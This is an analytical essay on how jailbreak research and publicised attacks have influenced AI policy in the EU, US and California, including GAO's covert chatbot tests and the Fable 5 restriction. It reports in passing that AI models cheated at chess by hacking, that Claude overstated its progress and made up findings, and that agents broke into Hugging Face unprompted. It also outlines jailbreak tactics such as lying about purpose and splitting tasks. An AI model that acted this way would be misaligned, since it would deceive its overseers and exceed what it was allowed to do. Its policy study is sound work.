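The code also requires signatories to search media reports, social media and research papers for serious incidents involving their models. Suppose a newspaper reports a universal jailbreak that makes a model help with cyberattacks. If nobody has used it to cause harm, it probably isn't a serious incident. But it may undermine the written case the developer had to make for releasing the model. If it does, the developer must revise the case and send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days of approving it. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer must strengthen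 the safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it.

Under the code, a news story can create a duty for a company more directly than under any of the other texts, but only if the company notices the story and judges it honestly. The leaders of the drafting warned that in the AI Office "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". The code also makes it easier for outsiders to publicise jailbreaks. Signatories may not retaliate against independent evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

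### The US government's test of DeepSeek

On September 30, 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, published its own jailbreak results. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its later version R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

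| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Answering openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% for R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model; 8% for US models |
| Agents obeying malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to obey as leading US models |
| Software engineering and hacking tasks | The best US model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model |
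| Cost of similar performance | One US model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model |
| Repeating inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as US models |

The gap between 94 and 8 per cent is far too large to be explained by the wording of the testers' instructions. But it depends on the jailbreak CAISI chose, because a model can resist one common jailbreak and have almost no defence against another. If gpt-oss was one of the American models in this test and 8 per cent is the average for all four, then gpt-oss complied with at most 32 per cent of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. In NBC's test the following month, which used different requests, gpt-oss complied 97.2 per cent of the time.

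NIST announced that DeepSeek's agents were "12 times as likely" as American ones to obey malicious instructions, but it omitted the underlying rates, which makes the figure hard to interpret. American agents might have obeyed 1 per cent of the instructions and DeepSeek's 12 per cent, or 8 and 96 per cent. NIST had earlier advised testers to adapt their attacks to new systems, count repeated attempts and look at results for each task as well as the average, but the announcement gives only the average.

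TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* states that CAISI ran the models on local machines. This is unlikely for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4, which the public can't download. CAISI probably used them through their developers' services, where filters outside the model may have blocked some requests. If so, part of the gap comes from comparing DeepSeek's models without such filters to US models with them. The comparison is still useful to a business that plans to run DeepSeek on its own computers, but it is weaker evidence of how well DeepSeek trained its models to refuse.

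The evaluation supported an existing policy. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, thanked the president for the plan and concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The jailbreak results don't establish that, because where a model was made may matter less than whether people can download it. NBC's jailbreak figure for gpt-oss, a downloadable American model, was higher than CAISI's for R1-0528.

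CAISI's later work gives less support to Lutnick's argument. In an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model that anyone can download, NIST reported that it seemed to resist jailbreaks better than the other downloadable Chinese models CAISI had tested. NIST also warned that people who run a downloadable model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. This is equally true of downloadable American models.

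Cisco's test of DeepSeek made news eight months before CAISI's and had a similar result, but NIST's announcement doesn't mention it. In its evaluation, CAISI warned app developers and consumers that DeepSeek's models might be risky, but it didn't impose a duty on anyone.

### California's SB 53

The day before CAISI published its results, California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how they use outsiders to check whether their safeguards work.

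The law doesn't set a standard that the safeguards must meet. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks. They may not make materially false statements about this, so a jailbreak could become evidence against a company that had exaggerated its defences.

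The analysis cites a classroom exercise at MIT, which Soice and colleagues described in a 2023 paper. Students without specialist training spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemics and got round the safeguards. The chatbots suggested four possible pathogens and explained how someone might obtain them. The analysis concludes that chatbots could make dangerous knowledge easier to get. It mentions no comparison group that had only a search engine, so the exercise didn't measure how much the chatbots added to what students could find by searching.

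The paper probably did not prompt the bill. SB 53 was meant to implement the recommendations of a group of experts that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. The committee's staff wrote the analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025. By then, the Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0 and the committee had approved an earlier version 10 to 0.

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the state when researchers find a universal jailbreak that gets its model to help with biological weapons. Misuse is reportable only once it causes catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But a developer must report when a model deceives the developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody gets hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher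 risk of catastrophe.

A cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". An attack in which a criminal jailbreaks a model and directs each step seems to fall outside the definition.

The law also doesn't count the risk from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. This exemption is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about marginal risk, and the committee's analysis lists it among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. But it doesn't apply if the only other source is another AI model of the same general kind, so a developer can't excuse a jailbreak by pointing out that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer. Anthropic's proposed severity scale would allow that excuse.

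### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2, 2026, doesn't mention jailbreaks or red-teaming and cites no research or news. It tells agencies to design secret tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to need special handling. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Tech Policy Press reported that a May draft had allowed 90 days.

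Trump's AI safety order is the closest example of evidence prompting a rule, but the evidence concerned what a model could do, not how easily people could jailbreak it. According to Alabama Public Radio's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), more powerful models had "spooked some federal officials". Anthropic's decision in April to limit the release of Mythos had caused particular alarm.

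A test of a model's hacking ability can show what harm a jailbreak could allow, but not how hard the model is to jailbreak. The 2023 order had covered both. Officials were still interested in safeguards, though. Anthropic says a jailbreak report led the government to restrict Claude Fable 5 less than two weeks after the president signed the new order.

### A report that recommends nothing

More than 100 experts contributed to the latest *International AI Safety Report*, published on February 3, 2026, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the report finds that safeguards are improving but attackers can still get round them, especially on downloadable models.

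A November 2025 update to the previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* made much the same case for layered defences as Anthropic, and found that prompt injection attacks were succeeding less often over time.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) notes that it summarises the science for policymakers and makes no specific recommendations. Its influence therefore depends on how others use it. For example, the committee's analysis of SB 53 took its main categories of risk from the report's January 2025 edition, along with what the report calls the "evidence dilemma": if governments act before the evidence is strong, their rules may be useless, but if they wait, it may be too late. Jailbreak research can ease this dilemma by revealing weak safeguards before anyone gets hurt.

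### What would a count of citations miss?

Overton, a commercial database, links policy documents to the research they cite. Someone could use it to count the official texts that cite jailbreak papers, but that count would be a poor measure of influence.

| Text | What it cites | What it does about jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Laws and earlier orders | Makes developers report red-teaming results |
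| EU code of practice | The AI Act and a RAND report on protecting models from theft, but no jailbreak study | Makes signatories test safeguards against jailbreaks |
| CAISI's announcement on DeepSeek | President Trump's AI Action Plan | Supports an existing policy on Chinese AI |
| SB 53 | The report by the governor's experts | Makes large developers describe outside checks on safeguards |
| Committee analysis of SB 53 | Research papers, news stories and developers' documents | Supports a bill that was close to passing |
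| *International AI Safety Report* | Scientific research | Informs policymakers without advising them |
| June 2026 executive order | Laws | Nothing directly |

The EU code would score zero, although it is the only one of these texts that explicitly requires developers to test their safeguards against jailbreaks. The *International AI Safety Report*, which makes no recommendations, would probably score highest.

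Citation counts don't include advice that officials receive directly. HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to find security flaws, sent comments to the drafters of the EU code. HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* claims that the final text reflects many of the company's recommendations, which included red-teaming, though no footnote credits them. The company benefits from seeming influential, and more than 1,000 participants took part in the process, so others may well have asked for the same things.

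The committee's analysis of SB 53 is good evidence that AI research can also reach a legislature through the news. It describes a study in which AI models that were losing at chess tried to cheat by hacking their opponent, but its footnote cites a story in Time instead of the study. A database limited to citations of academic papers would miss this example.

Citation counts can understate or overstate a paper's influence when official documents borrow from other documents. The analysis relies heavily on the *International AI Safety Report*, so a jailbreak study summarised there could influence the analysis without appearing in its footnotes. But if ten other legislatures copied the paragraph about the MIT exercise, the paper cited in it would gain ten citations even if none of their staff had read it. A search for papers with "jailbreak" in the title would miss that paper, because its title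 is about biotechnology.

Governments also cite their own work. In a later article on attacks that hijack AI agents, NIST cited its own DeepSeek evaluation as evidence that the problem was serious. Nobody outside the government will be able to count what officials cite in the classified tests that the June 2026 order created.

Comparing drafts would be a better way to look for influence. The EU code's safety chapter went through several rounds of drafting over nine months, and Cisco's test of DeepSeek made news partway through. If the requirement to withstand jailbreaks first appeared in the next draft, the news may have contributed, and researchers could ask the drafters about it. If the requirement was there from the start, Cisco's test can't have been the reason for it.

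### Which beliefs do the texts reflect?

None of these texts presents safety as hopeless. Requiring developers to test and improve their safeguards would be pointless if every safeguard were useless. The most pessimistic passage is NIST's warning about downloadable models, which applies only to people who run the models themselves.

The 2023 executive order shows some influence of the belief that safety is mainly about offensive content. Its examples of what red-teaming might find began with "harmful or discriminatory outputs", although the specific dangers that companies had to report were much more serious. The EU code mentions hateful content as something developers might consider, but the four risks they must always assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. CAISI's evaluation, however, mixes security with political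 speech by listing Chinese propaganda alongside jailbreaks as a reason to distrust DeepSeek.

SB 53 comes closest to treating jailbreaks as trivial, because it doesn't require developers to report one that hasn't caused a catastrophe. But its drafters clearly took the danger seriously, and they may simply have wanted to spare companies from reporting every flaw. The lack of safeguards in the June 2026 order is even harder to interpret, since officials can care about safeguards without including them in an order about hacking ability.

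When these texts discuss jailbreaks, they mostly treat them as a misuse problem, and they cover misalignment separately. The 2023 order covered models that could evade human control through deception. The EU code requires developers to guard against models that hide their abilities during tests, and SB 53 covers models that escape their developer's control.

The June 2026 order contains nothing comparable. It directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which assumes that a person chose the target. Seven weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a target no human had given them.

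## How have legislators responded to publicised attacks?

Legislators can respond to news by writing to a company, holding a hearing or introducing a bill, though most bills are never passed. The US Congress took at least one of these steps after DeepSeek's arrival in early 2025, after Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in November 2025, and after a government watchdog published the results of covert tests of four chatbots in November 2026. What Congress would have done without the publicity is less clear.

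### The bills against DeepSeek

On January 31, 2025, Cisco published a test in which an attack program got DeepSeek's R1 to comply with all 50 harmful requests. On February 6, two members of the House intelligence committee, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Darin LaHood, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. The bill would bar federal employees from using the app on government-owned electronics. The dates alone might suggest that the jailbreaks prompted the bill.

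The sponsors gave other reasons for the ban. PBS's *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices* quotes Gottheimer as saying that the Chinese Communist Party would use any available tool to "spew harmful disinformation, and collect data on Americans". LaHood's statement, in Scripps News' *Bipartisan effort to ban DeepSeek on government devices amid national security concerns*, was about the party obtaining "sensitive government or personal data". Neowin's *Democrats and Republicans want to ban DeepSeek on government devices* reports that the bill followed an analysis by the head of Feroot Security, who had "no doubt" that DeepSeek was sending American users' data to China. TechTarget's *DeepSeek, data privacy on lawmakers' radar* reports that the sponsors also cited research linking DeepSeek's code to China Mobile's American subsidiary.

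A security company's finding therefore helped produce a bill, but both the finding and the bill were about where data goes. Banning DeepSeek from government devices would keep officials' messages off Chinese servers, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading R1 at home and jailbreaking it.

The bill would almost certainly have appeared without Cisco's test. Fox Business' *House reps unveil bill banning DeepSeek from US government devices* reports that Congress had already banned TikTok from government devices over similar concerns. The sponsors even copied the earlier bill's name. South Korea, Australia and Taiwan also had bans on DeepSeek. The US government's jailbreak results for DeepSeek can't have influenced the bill, because they came out nearly eight months later.

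A broader proposal, the No Adversarial AI Act, would keep federal agencies from using models built in China, Iran, Russia or North Korea. One of its sponsors, quoted in TechRadar's *New bill could see DeepSeek and Chinese AI models banned*, justified it by declaring "a new Cold War". The ban would depend on where a model was built, regardless of how well it resisted jailbreaks.

The device ban made little progress despite the attention. The Senate version, introduced on February 27, 2025, was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 765 (119th) Congressional Activities*.

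### The espionage campaign

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic reported that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, financial institutions and government agencies. Several of the break-ins succeeded. The attackers had misled Claude about their purpose and split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked routine. This was a jailbreak by the definition used here, and unlike most jailbreaks in the news, it had real victims.

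Thirteen days later, three Republican committee and subcommittee chairs asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify on December 17. In their letter, they summarised the campaign and called it "consequential for U.S. homeland security" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). Axios noted that no Anthropic executive had yet appeared before Congress to discuss the campaign (*Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*, 2025).

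According to the letter, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical workload", while humans made the main decisions, such as when to exploit a weakness and what to steal. The figure comes from Anthropic, and outsiders would find it hard to check. The letter's 12 footnotes cite only two sources, Anthropic's report and an article in The Wall Street Journal.

Anthropic did report that Claude had overstated its progress and made up credentials and findings. The committee repeated these limits and wrote that the attack was "largely executed without human intervention". Other accounts were less careful, and by April 2026 Politico was describing the campaign as the first documented case of a "fully automated" cyberattack.

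The committee wrote that the attack had happened "even when providers maintain strong safeguards", but it did not conclude that safeguards are useless. It also wrote that the abilities that help attackers are critical for defence. The letter proposed no new rule, and CyberScoop reported that it commended Anthropic for disclosing the campaign.

Parts of the government would have known about the attack without any publicity, because Anthropic worked with the authorities during its ten-day response, well before it published anything. But the committee cited the published report and the newspaper article as its reasons for writing to Amodei, so his invitation probably depended on them. The hearing might have happened anyway, since its title, "The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape", suggests that the committee already wanted a hearing on new technology and that the news changed whom it invited.

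A leak of source material for Anthropic's coding tool prompted Gottheimer to write to Amodei in April 2026, asking why the company had rolled back some of its internal safety protocols. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reports that the letter cited the earlier campaign in which Chinese hackers used Claude. Gottheimer's stated worry, however, was that a rival might copy Claude and America might lose its "competitive edge".

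### The watchdog's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, published *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* on November 18, 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, had asked it to find out how people could misuse commercial AI. In spring 2026 its investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, randomly assigning two to a scenario about a bombing and the other two to one about the electricity grid.

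The investigators posed as ordinary subscribers who knew little about AI. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), which draws on the full report, they first tried ready-made prompts from sources such as NIST and academic studies, but these failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised, using what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". They had planned to give up on any chatbot whose safeguards they could not bypass within 24 working hours, but they bypassed each one's in under 12.

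GAO judged all four plans viable, meaning someone could probably carry them out. Its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an electricity industry expert, and visited some of the places the chatbots had suggested. Most jailbreak tests get much less checking. However, the investigators did not check every step, and some details were wrong. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* that one chatbot's map had roads in the wrong places.

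### What can one test per chatbot show?

GAO tested each chatbot once. One successful attempt proves that a safeguard can fail, but gives little indication of how often it does. A chatbot with only a 5 per cent chance of failing within the time allowed could still fail its single test.

Together, the four results are stronger evidence than any one of them alone. If every chatbot had the same chance p of giving way, the chance of all four giving way would be p⁴, which stays below 5 per cent until p reaches about 47 per cent. It would therefore be surprising if these chatbots, as a group, only rarely gave way to a patient investigator. One of the four could still have been much more resistant than the others.

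Readers can't use the tests to rank the chatbots. GAO did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan, and one that helped with the grid might have refused to help with the bomb. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's work on IT and cybersecurity, said the tests were not "a statistically significant sample".

A late 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN was better suited to comparisons because it covered ten chatbots in 18 scenarios about violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97 per cent, while Claude discouraged violence in 76 per cent. But the chatbots' help included things like campus maps, which are much less than a viable plan.

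OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies and that three of them, or 0.9 per cent, fell short of its current policies. GAO judged the whole exchange and found that ChatGPT had failed its only test. Although OpenAI was assessing its own product, both findings could be right, because someone can assemble a dangerous operation from requests that look routine one at a time, as the spies who used Claude had done.

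### Did the chatbots add anything?

GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" but says the chatbots assembled it into plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". This claim about uplift partly answers the objection that jailbreaks don't matter because the facts are already online.

But GAO did not measure the time saved, so "weeks or months" is a guess, though a reasonable one by people who know the subject. According to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), the companies objected that GAO had no control group to show what a search engine could have provided. They were right, and GAO could have given a second team the same two scenarios and 24 hours but no chatbot, then asked the same experts to judge both sets of plans.

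The companies' other replies were harder to assess. OpenAI and Google said GAO had tested older models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said the investigators' paid American account had a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. Anthropic wrote that it could not verify the findings, but did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by lying about a request's purpose (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

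All four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the spring. GAO could check this claim by repeating the tests, which took less than 48 hours of work with the chatbots in total. Otherwise, senators will be discussing models that the companies have since replaced. The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, and GAO released the report a month later.

### The headlines

Unlike the headlines about DAN or Grok, those about GAO's tests left no doubt that the subject was dangerous, but they tended to omit that the chatbots had refused at first. The headline of CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* adds "when asked to", which suggests that asking was enough. The headline of Gliha and Freeman (2026), *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, also leaves out the safeguards. Dille (2026) mentions them just below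 the headline *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, but only to say that they "failed".

Fortune ran the most misleading headline, which said that Washington had caught four chatbots planning terror attacks. Government employees had spent hours talking the chatbots into it, but a reader could easily think that the chatbots had been plotting by themselves, which would be misalignment. Lichtenberg's article under the headline is careful and includes a paragraph that begins "The caveats matter."

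The best of these headlines was ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Only a few extra words make clear that this was a test, that people were using the models and that the models had safeguards.

### What will Congress do about it?

Hassan is due to become chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January 2027, and promised that one of its first hearings would be about AI risks. She also wants to block the release of models without adequate safeguards, make companies report illegal activity to the police, and set up a continuing process for updating protections. GAO made no recommendations, so none of these plans came from it.

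Hassan's interest in the subject can't have come from the headlines either, since she had commissioned the tests. She must have asked for the audit by December 2025, when GAO began it. She may have been reacting to earlier news, such as Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025, but there is no evidence of that.

If GAO had found nothing or never published its report, Hassan would still have become chair and would probably still have held a hearing on AI. She had other examples to use. ABC News notes that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada had used AI to plan mass shootings. The report gave her new evidence from a nonpartisan source and a day of national coverage. It may make other senators more willing to support her proposals, but that won't be clear until they vote.

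This case fits the idea of news as an arena better than that of news as a source of information, because a legislator ordered the research, announced its results and used the coverage to promote a hearing. Researchers who counted the days between the headlines and Hassan's promise would find an immediate response, but they would largely reverse cause and effect.

### What do legislators believe about AI risk?

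There seems to be no published survey of whether members of Congress or their staff think safeguards are worth having. The nearest evidence is what a few House members told reporters on April 22, 2026, after a closed-door demonstration of "jailbroken" AI. Researchers from a centre funded by the Department of Homeland Security ran the demonstration, and the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) reproduces the news story.

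The members could question the models directly. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chair, asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer "in under three seconds". Gabe Evans said that models without guardrails had answered questions about making a nuclear bomb. August Pfluger called it "really scary, because what AI is supposed to do is have some guardrails". Andy Ogles was struck that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf".

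None of these legislators treated the danger as trivial or talked about offensive content. Pfluger's remark suggests he believes guardrails normally work, which is nearly the opposite of hopelessness. Hassan warned that a major attack is inevitable "if Congress does not act", which likewise implies she thinks action would help.

But four remarks are poor evidence of what 435 House members think. All four speakers were Republicans, although the committee had invited the whole House. Members who found the demonstration unimpressive had little reason to tell a reporter. Politicians' public statements also don't always match what they believe.

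Legislators may also have drawn a slightly wrong lesson from the demonstration. The models they saw were "abliterated", meaning somebody had disabled the mechanism that makes them refuse requests. Only someone who can modify a model directly can do this, so it isn't a jailbreak. The briefers used the term "abliterated", but Politico called the models "jailbroken" in its headline. A legislator who confuses the two might respond by ordering OpenAI to improve ChatGPT's safeguards, which would not affect a modified model on someone's laptop.

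Politico also doesn't mention anyone checking whether the answers were any good. A fast answer about nuclear weapons is frightening to watch, but viewers can't tell from its speed whether the answer would work.

A committee that held another such demonstration could measure its effect on legislators' beliefs by inviting a random half of the House offices one month and the other half the next, and sending all of them a short anonymous survey in between. The offices still waiting would be the control group. Even if all 435 replied, the formula for the missing experiment implies that the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 13 percentage points or more. But the members' reactions suggest that a live demonstration has a much stronger effect than a news story, so a difference that large is possible.

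### Which remedies did legislators propose?

The proposals that followed these cases would do quite different things about jailbreaks, and about models that misbehave without being asked.

| Proposal | Effect on jailbreaks | Effect on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ban DeepSeek from government devices | Almost none, since attackers can use their own devices | Protects only the government, and only from DeepSeek |
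| Ban agencies from using models from four countries | Almost none, for the same reason | Protects only agencies, and only from those countries' models |
| Block the release of models without adequate safeguards | Potentially large, depending on what "adequate" means | Potentially large, if testers also look for unprompted misbehaviour |
| Make companies report illegal activity to the police | Helps the police stop attackers whom the company has noticed | Unclear, since there may be no criminal to report |
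| Keep safeguards up to date | Makes old jailbreaks stop working | Small, unless the updates cover the model's own conduct |

Hassan's proposal to block unsafe releases is the most ambitious, but its effect would depend almost entirely on how the law defined "unsafe". The UK's AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it reported testing up to late 2025, so a law that required safeguards to withstand experts would have blocked all of those systems. A law that required them to withstand only ready-made prompts would have allowed the release of all four chatbots GAO tested. A workable standard would have to fall between these, perhaps by setting a minimum cost or number of hours for a given type of attacker to jailbreak a system.

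Reporting illegal activity would depend on companies noticing it in time. According to Brinsa, one company suspended GAO's undercover account, but only after the test ended. A real attacker would already have had the plan. Still, the police would have had a name, or at least a payment card, before anybody carried out the plan.

Legislators have hardly addressed liability in response to these cases, probably because a demonstration has no victim who could sue. By contrast, after a shooting at Florida State University whose suspect had allegedly discussed the plans with ChatGPT, Florida's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI and expanded it in April 2026. If most publicity comes from tests, legislators will tend to hear more about standards and testing than about compensation.

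### Does jailbreak news push other risks aside?

All three cases led legislators to think about misuse by foreigners, criminals or terrorists. At a 2026 hearing of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, one speaker asked the audience to imagine "a Chinese state cyber actor" using a model that finds unknown flaws faster than any human team (Tech Policy Press, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). In this scenario, the model does what its user wants, so the danger comes from the user.

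The choice of committee, rather than jailbreak news, explains much of the focus on misuse. Most of these responses came from the homeland security committees, which deal with terrorism and cyberattacks and would have asked about misuse anyway. Job losses and discrimination belong mainly to other committees, so their absence from these hearings doesn't show that Congress ignored them.

Jailbreaks did not dominate Congress's wider agenda on AI either. In the week of the April demonstration, President Trump was urging Congress to override state AI laws, in a proposal whose guardrails included better protection for children. Legislators proposed a remedy for misalignment, the bill on shutting down powerful systems, in the week OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. They seem to pick remedies that match the latest incident. If so, jailbreak stories steer them towards remedies for misuse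 only while those stories outnumber stories about other kinds of incident.

Legislators have limited time, however, and a hearing on one risk leaves less for others. Coverage of GAO's report competed for attention with a problem that had already disrupted services. The same week, the director of national intelligence attributed an outage on the National Security Agency's classified network to the patching of newly discovered software flaws. AI has helped researchers find so many flaws that the year's count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. People were using AI as intended, to make software safer, and the hurried repairs caused the disruption. GAO's report doesn't cover this problem, and none of Hassan's three proposals would address it.

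Researchers could test whether jailbreak news draws attention away from other risks by sorting every congressional hearing on AI since 2023 by its main subject, such as misuse, misalignment, jobs, bias or children. If misuse hearings became more common after prominent jailbreak stories while the total stayed the same, other subjects must have received fewer hearings. If the total also rose, the stories may have brought AI more attention without taking any from other risks. Researchers would need to exclude hearings like Hassan's, where the chair commissioned the story.

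## Did a jailbreak report cause the US restriction of Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its two most powerful models, the US government forced it to withdraw them because of concerns that seem to have started with a jailbreak. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that the government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide use. Of the policies that have followed a jailbreak, this is the one that a jailbreak most plausibly caused.

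### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to help defend their software. Fable 5 was for everyone else, with safeguards meant to block its hacking abilities.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells US officials that Amazon's researchers have jailbroken Fable 5 |
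| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| June 26 | The Commerce Department lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifts the export controls |
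| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the company about the jailbreak before telling the government. According to Fortune's *Inside Trump’s Anthropic crackdown*, Jassy then mentioned the jailbreak on a White House call about something else, and officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to review the findings. The NSA replied that Fable's guardrails could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026).

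Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreigners living in the US, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

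### Two accounts of the same day

Anthropic responded that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It wrote that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over such findings, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

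The next day, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). Sacks said he believed this after talking to people inside and outside government, so he may not have heard the calls himself. A senior official quoted by Fox Business blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

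The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model. An official could fairly call this response a refusal, and Anthropic could just as fairly complain that nobody had explained the threat.

The accounts conflict over when the government first raised the matter. Officials say they spent hours on Friday pleading with the company. A source close to Anthropic told Nolan that the company had heard nothing about a national security threat before the 90-minute deadline. If that deadline ran out at 2:30 p.m., officials waited nearly three hours before sending the letter.

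| Claim | Who makes it | Outside support |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers got Fable to do something its safeguards should have blocked | Both sides | An outside expert who read Amazon's report describes the same result, but thinks it was harmless |
| Weaker models can do the same | Anthropic | The same expert and about 100 security professionals broadly agree |
| Someone could strip away Fable's guardrails | The NSA, according to unnamed sources | None, since the NSA's review is not public |
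| Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model | Sacks and unnamed officials | None |
| The government knew about the release and did not object | A source close to Anthropic | None |
| A China-linked group had access to Mythos | One unnamed source | None, and Anthropic says officials never raised it |
| The company's dispute with the Pentagon played no part | Sacks | None, and the defence secretary's comments suggest otherwise |

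### How serious was the jailbreak?

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, appears to be the only outside expert who has read Amazon's report. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used software with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable at first refused to look for the flaws, but the researchers got similar help another way. Moussouris considers that help ordinary defensive work that the model should do.

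Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, though she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also serves on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the agency that issued the order.

Anthropic's description became slightly less reassuring. On June 12, the company mentioned only minor flaws. On June 30, it acknowledged that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. It added that every model it tested, including its much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

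If those tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities, so officials may have worried less about these particular flaws than about what someone might unlock next, a worry that Haiku's results don't address.

A universal jailbreak would have justified the restriction, but there is no sign that anyone had found one. Anthropic reports that testers found none in thousands of hours of work before the launch. FAR.AI's automated attacks in July found none either, though Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards by then. The main evidence on the other side is the NSA's reported view, but the phrase "strip away" could describe anything from one bypassed refusal to the loss of every safeguard.

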